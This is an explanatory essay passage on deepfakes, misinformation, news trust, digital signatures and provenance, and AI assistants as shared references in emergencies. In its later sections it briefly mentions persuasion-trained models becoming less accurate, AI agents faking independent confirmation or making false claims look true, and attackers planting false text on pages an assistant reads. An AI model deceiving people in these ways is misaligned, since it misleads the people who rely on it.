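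Doctored photographs did not have that effect, Rini argues, partly because people could turn to video. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos of the incident from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked two matching ones overnight. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini says "We're falling down one ledge at a time," and doubts that people will have another kind of evidence to turn to once video is easy to fake.

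Don Fallis, another philosopher, describes the damage as a matter of degree. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that fakes reduce the information videos carry. Cavedon-Taylor explains Fallis's definition in *Deepfakes*. A signal carries information about an event if people are more likely to receive it when the event has happened than when it hasn't. The bigger the difference, the more information it carries.

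Suppose a depositor thinks there is a 10% chance that her bank is closing, and then sees a video of the finance minister announcing it. If the bank were closing, she would have a 90% chance of seeing such a video. If it were not closing and forgeries were rare, she would have perhaps a 1% chance. She should then be 91% sure that the bank is closing. If forgers raise that 1% to 30%, she should be only 25% sure, even if this video is genuine.

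Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply that the threat may still be negligible, and compare deepfakes to animal mimicry. Some harmless milk snakes keep predators away because they have the bright colours of venomous coral snakes. If there were too many mimics, predators would learn to ignore the colours, and mimicry would stop working. Similarly, if forgers flooded the world with fake videos, people would soon stop believing them. Forgery also takes resources, and people punish it.

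But the coral snake loses its protection too. If people ignore every video of the health minister, a forger gains nothing by making one, but the minister can't use video to warn anyone either. A nuisance also doesn't always fade as people get used to it. Cavedon-Taylor gives the example of internet trolling, which became common and then developed into worse forms, such as swatting.

A better answer, from Habgood-Coote, is that people seldom rely on a single recording. They also rely on journalists, rivals and neighbours to spread important news and expose mistakes. A resident who sees a video of a burst dam can reason that if the dam had burst, she would have heard about it from someone else by now. Cavedon-Taylor summarises a similar argument by Keith Raymond Harris, that viewers can judge a video by who presents it.

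This works well for last week's news. Ten minutes after a dam bursts, though, most residents would not have heard about it from anyone else, so they can infer very little from silence. Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also outdated. In 2023 it was reasonable to point to the clumsy deepfakes of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents and to the skill needed to make a good one, but forgers now need much less.

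### Does more false content mean more belief in it?

AI can produce false stories quickly, but people have limited time to read them. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that the amount of misinformation people consume depends mainly on how much they want. The internet already contains far more of it than anyone reads. The average user sees very little, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. People in that group tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

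More convincing fakes might not change much either. If 2% of what people read is misleading, and AI makes misleading stories so appealing that people read twice as many, the share would still be under 4%. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before people read more of it than reliable content. They see no reason to expect such a gap, because AI also helps honest journalists.

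They were equally doubtful that AI could persuade people by tailoring falsehoods to each of them, partly because the models of 2023 knew nothing about individual users. Developers are now giving assistants long memories, but tailoring may matter less than people fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about political issues. Adapting the arguments to each person made little difference. Training a model to be persuasive had a much larger effect, but it also tended to make the model less accurate.

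Evidence from elections has so far favoured the sceptics. Before the many national elections of 2024, prominent commentators predicted a flood of AI misinformation. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed those elections and found that the large effects had not occurred and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

But an election campaign is a favourable test for their argument, because it lasts for months, many voters have already made up their minds, and rival parties have strong reasons to expose a fake. In an emergency, people urgently want news that nobody has had time to check. Most of the people DeYoung and colleagues surveyed in Hawaii responded to the missile alert by looking for more information, and they would have looked just as hard if a forger had been ready to supply false information.

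A false message doesn't always need a large audience to have an effect. A false picture of a broken bridge in Lancaster stopped 32 trains because it reached the one organisation that had to act on it. In April 2025, a false tariff headline moved share prices after a few accounts and a television channel repeated it to traders. Either event would barely change an average taken across all internet users.

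Simon and colleagues also discuss people who dismiss real evidence as fake. They argue that this doesn't depend on AI, since politicians could already claim that real evidence had been edited with older tools, and that whether it works depends largely on partisanship and prior trust. This is a good reason not to blame every such denial on AI, but it is less reassuring about coordination, because institutions that all believe the evidence can still stop acting together if they doubt each other.

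They caution that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. They also warn that alarming people about AI could make them trust accurate news less.

### Can scarcity make trust more valuable?

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) have since worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected newspaper based in Munich, to test how such warnings affect its readers. One group took a quiz in which they saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The comparison group saw similar pictures, all of them real, and had to say which countries they showed.

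People tend to overrate their own skill at spotting deepfakes, according to research cited in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, so the first quiz was deliberately very hard. Readers got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the comparison group, Campante and colleagues reported when they presented further results in July 2026.

Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations (0.05 in the 2026 presentation), and they trusted even the Süddeutsche Zeitung a little less. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% over the next three days, a rate of about one extra visit per reader every nine days. Five months later, about 3% of the subscribers among them had cancelled, compared with about 4% of subscribers in the comparison group.

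Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers choose a source by how accurate they expect it to be. Suppose that a newspaper's errors have a variance of 1 and a social media feed's have a variance of 4. AI fakes raise the feed's variance to 7, but the newspaper's rises only to 1.5 because it checks its pictures. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before, but they have more reason to choose it because the feed's accuracy has fallen further.

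This gives newspapers a reason to invest in checking. Campante and colleagues estimate that the lower cancellation rate was worth €456,000 a year to the Süddeutsche Zeitung. One of the researchers works for the paper, but the figures on visits and cancellations come from its records, not from what readers said they would do.

Of the 17,199 people who completed a quiz, 94% already subscribed, so they were not typical of the public. The extra visits came from heavy readers, not from people who rarely visited the site. A person with no trusted newspaper may come away from such a quiz trusting everything less. The worry may not last, since a February 2026 survey of a different group of 1,683 people found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation.

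A larger trial could show whether the result holds for subscribers who did not volunteer for a quiz. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) is a registered experiment with about 150,000 subscribers in three groups. One group received an email linking to an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, the second received an email about another story, and the third received no email. Comparing the second and third groups shows how much of any change comes from simply getting an email. The trial ran in September and October 2025, but its registry entry gives no results. The trial also covers only subscribers, so it can't show what happens to people without a trusted source.

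Even if everyone found an accurate source, they might not all find the same one. Suppose the manager of a bus company and the chief of police read different newspapers, both accurate, and each is 95% sure of a flood warning in their own paper. In the earlier example, an agency needed at least a 60% chance of success before it would act. If the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the police have seen and believed the same warning, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, so the manager keeps the buses in the depot and the two agencies fail to act together.

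Rival newspapers can fix this by printing the same official warning and reporting that the others have printed it too. If that made the manager 90% sure of the police, the chance of success would rise to about 86%. Loyal readers can therefore recover common knowledge across a society, but only if their newspapers agree on whose announcement counts. Where each party's supporters trust only their own outlets, scarcity could make every outlet more valuable to its readers while leaving opposing supporters unable to coordinate with each other.

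### Proving who issued a message

A forger who can copy a minister's face and voice still can't copy her digital signature, because it depends on a secret number that she never reveals. This would let newspapers, hospitals and phones confirm within a fraction of a second that a statement came from her ministry. Real signatures use enormous numbers, but small ones show how a common type, called RSA, works:

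1. The ministry publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret.
2. Software turns the statement into a short number, called a hash, that changes if anyone edits a single letter. Suppose it is 4.
3. The ministry raises 4 to the power of its secret number, 7, which gives 16,384. It divides this by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
4. A hospital receives the statement and the signature. It raises 16 to the power of the public number, 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
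5. The hospital computes the hash of the statement it received. If this is also 4, the signature is valid.

If someone changes the statement so that its hash becomes 5, the hospital's check still gives 4, so the hospital can tell that the statement was changed. To sign the new version, the forger needs the secret number. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work it out, but real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no ordinary computer can factor. The hospital also has to know that 33 and 3 belong to the ministry. It usually learns this from a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation it already trusts.

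C2PA, an industry standard for provenance, applies the same idea to a file's history. A camera that supports it attaches a signed record of when and how it took a picture, along with the picture's hash. If an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a signed entry recording the crop. The newspaper can sign the version it publishes, and a reader's software can then check each signature and whether the picture still matches the record.

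None of this shows that a message is true. Hawaii's missile alert came from an authorised officer at the right terminal, so a signature would only have made it more convincing. Argentina's government could have signed its false inflation figures every month. A camera can sign an accurate recording of a staged scene, and a thief who steals a ministry's secret number can sign anything. Even valid proof that the ministry wrote a statement doesn't help someone who thinks the ministry lies. Habgood-Coote complains that people too often treat social problems as if they needed new technology, and that complaint has merit here.

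A missing provenance record is also weak evidence of forgery until nearly everyone uses such records. Suppose 90% of the pictures a newsroom receives are genuine, and that a tenth of the genuine ones and none of the fakes carry a record. A picture without a record is still 89% likely to be genuine, so an editor has little reason to reject it. If 99% of genuine pictures carried records, a picture without one would be only 8% likely to be genuine. Forgers would then find it much harder to get their pictures accepted, but so would a witness whose old phone can't attach a record to a real picture of a burst dam.

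Digital signatures are routine on the web, where browsers use them every time they open a secure page. Provenance records for pictures are much less common. In 2023, Leica began selling a camera that creates them, and in 2025 Google added them to photographs from its Pixel 10 phones. But many older devices can't produce them, and websites often strip them out when compressing uploads. Going into 2026, it was still ordinary for a picture to have no record.

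Signatures could also fail if someone worked out the secret numbers used to make them. A large enough quantum computer could do this for RSA by factoring the public number. A forger could then sign statements as the ministry and read its encrypted messages, because RSA signatures and RSA encryption both depend on the public number being hard to factor.

Cryptographers have designed newer methods to resist quantum computers. In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, adopted one of them, ML-DSA, as a standard for digital signatures.

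The timing of a cryptographic break matters more for emergency messages than for secrets. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, but nobody can forge a signature on a flood warning that a hospital has already checked and acted on. If agencies replace their old signatures before anyone can break them, their future warnings will be safe, although old signed documents may need fresh protection.

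### AI assistants as a common reference

Millions of people already ask AI assistants to explain the news. If a forged evacuation order reached them all at once, their assistants could check it against the official website and tell them it was false. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that AI could become an "epistemic backstop" in this way, flagging errors and deception as people encounter them. AI could also automate much of what fact-checkers now do by hand, such as collecting evidence and finding where a picture first appeared.

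Experimental evidence suggests that assistants can correct firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a language model. The model responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

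Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A company or government that controlled a popular assistant could use that persuasiveness to spread a falsehood. Both experiments measured what participants believed, but not whether they expected their neighbours to believe it too. A private conversation gives people little reason to expect that.

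A shared assistant changes the pattern of mistakes as well as their number. Suppose 100 hospitals each have to judge whether a flood will reach them. If they use separate sources that are each wrong 5% of the time, about five hospitals will be wrong in a typical flood, and the others can help them. If they all rely on one assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, they will make fewer mistakes in total, but in one flood in a hundred every hospital will make the same mistake and none will be able to help.

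Agreement is useful in itself when institutions have to act together, so some extra risk that they all make the same mistake may be acceptable. But people may mistake agreement for confirmation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that AI agents could produce reports that seem to come from several independent sources when they don't. Some agents could also make a false claim look true. For example, an agent that expects a share price to fall might sell the shares, and other agents could take the resulting fall as evidence that the prediction was right.

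An assistant's knowledge is also most likely to be out of date in an emergency. Most accuracy tests use fixed sets of questions, so they don't test whether an assistant keeps up with an evacuation zone that can change within the hour. An assistant that gives the morning's boundary in the afternoon could send people into danger with a confident, well-written answer. An attacker might also plant false text on pages the assistant reads.

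*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends testing how well agents keep up with new information and requiring them to show which evidence they used and what would change their conclusion. In a flood, an assistant might quote a 2 p.m. evacuation order, link to it, and say that a later order would replace it. This would help people catch errors if they still had another source to check. The paper also proposes protected "knowledge sanctuaries" to preserve people's ability to manage without AI.

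### Can people adapt in time?

The sceptics and the pessimists agree more than they seem to. Rini accepts that people lived without recordings before the 19th century, relying on newspapers and eyewitnesses, and might in principle do so again. But nobody alive has grown up with those habits. People could become too trusting or too suspicious during the change, and Rini doubts that the old habits would suit a world of instant global communication. Habgood-Coote's history offers some support for this worry, since newspapers were touching up photographs in the 1880s and some still published fakes in the 1920s and 1930s.

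The length of such a transition matters because a crisis can come before it ends. Suppose a country faces an emergency requiring nationwide joint action once every five years on average, at random times. If people take two years to develop reliable new habits, there is about a one-in-three chance that an emergency will come first. If they take 40 years, roughly as long as they took with press photographs, an emergency is almost certain to come first.

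Sceptics can answer that people don't have to wait for the whole culture to change. A ministry can start signing its statements this year, and a hospital can learn in an afternoon how to check them. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers changed their habits within days of taking a quiz. Such preparation also works quickly when needed, as Hawaii's dedicated line to the counties did two minutes after the false alert.

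But preparation helps only with the signals and partners that people thought of beforehand. In a new kind of crisis, a hospital may need help from a company it has never worked with, or have to act on a statement from an agency whose signature it has never checked. It would have only minutes to decide whom to trust, while the company decided whether to trust the hospital. Studies of elections and newspaper subscribers follow people for days or months, during which mistakes can be discovered and people can change their minds. They provide little evidence about what institutions would do in the first 20 minutes of a crisis, when people could die while an institution waits for better information.
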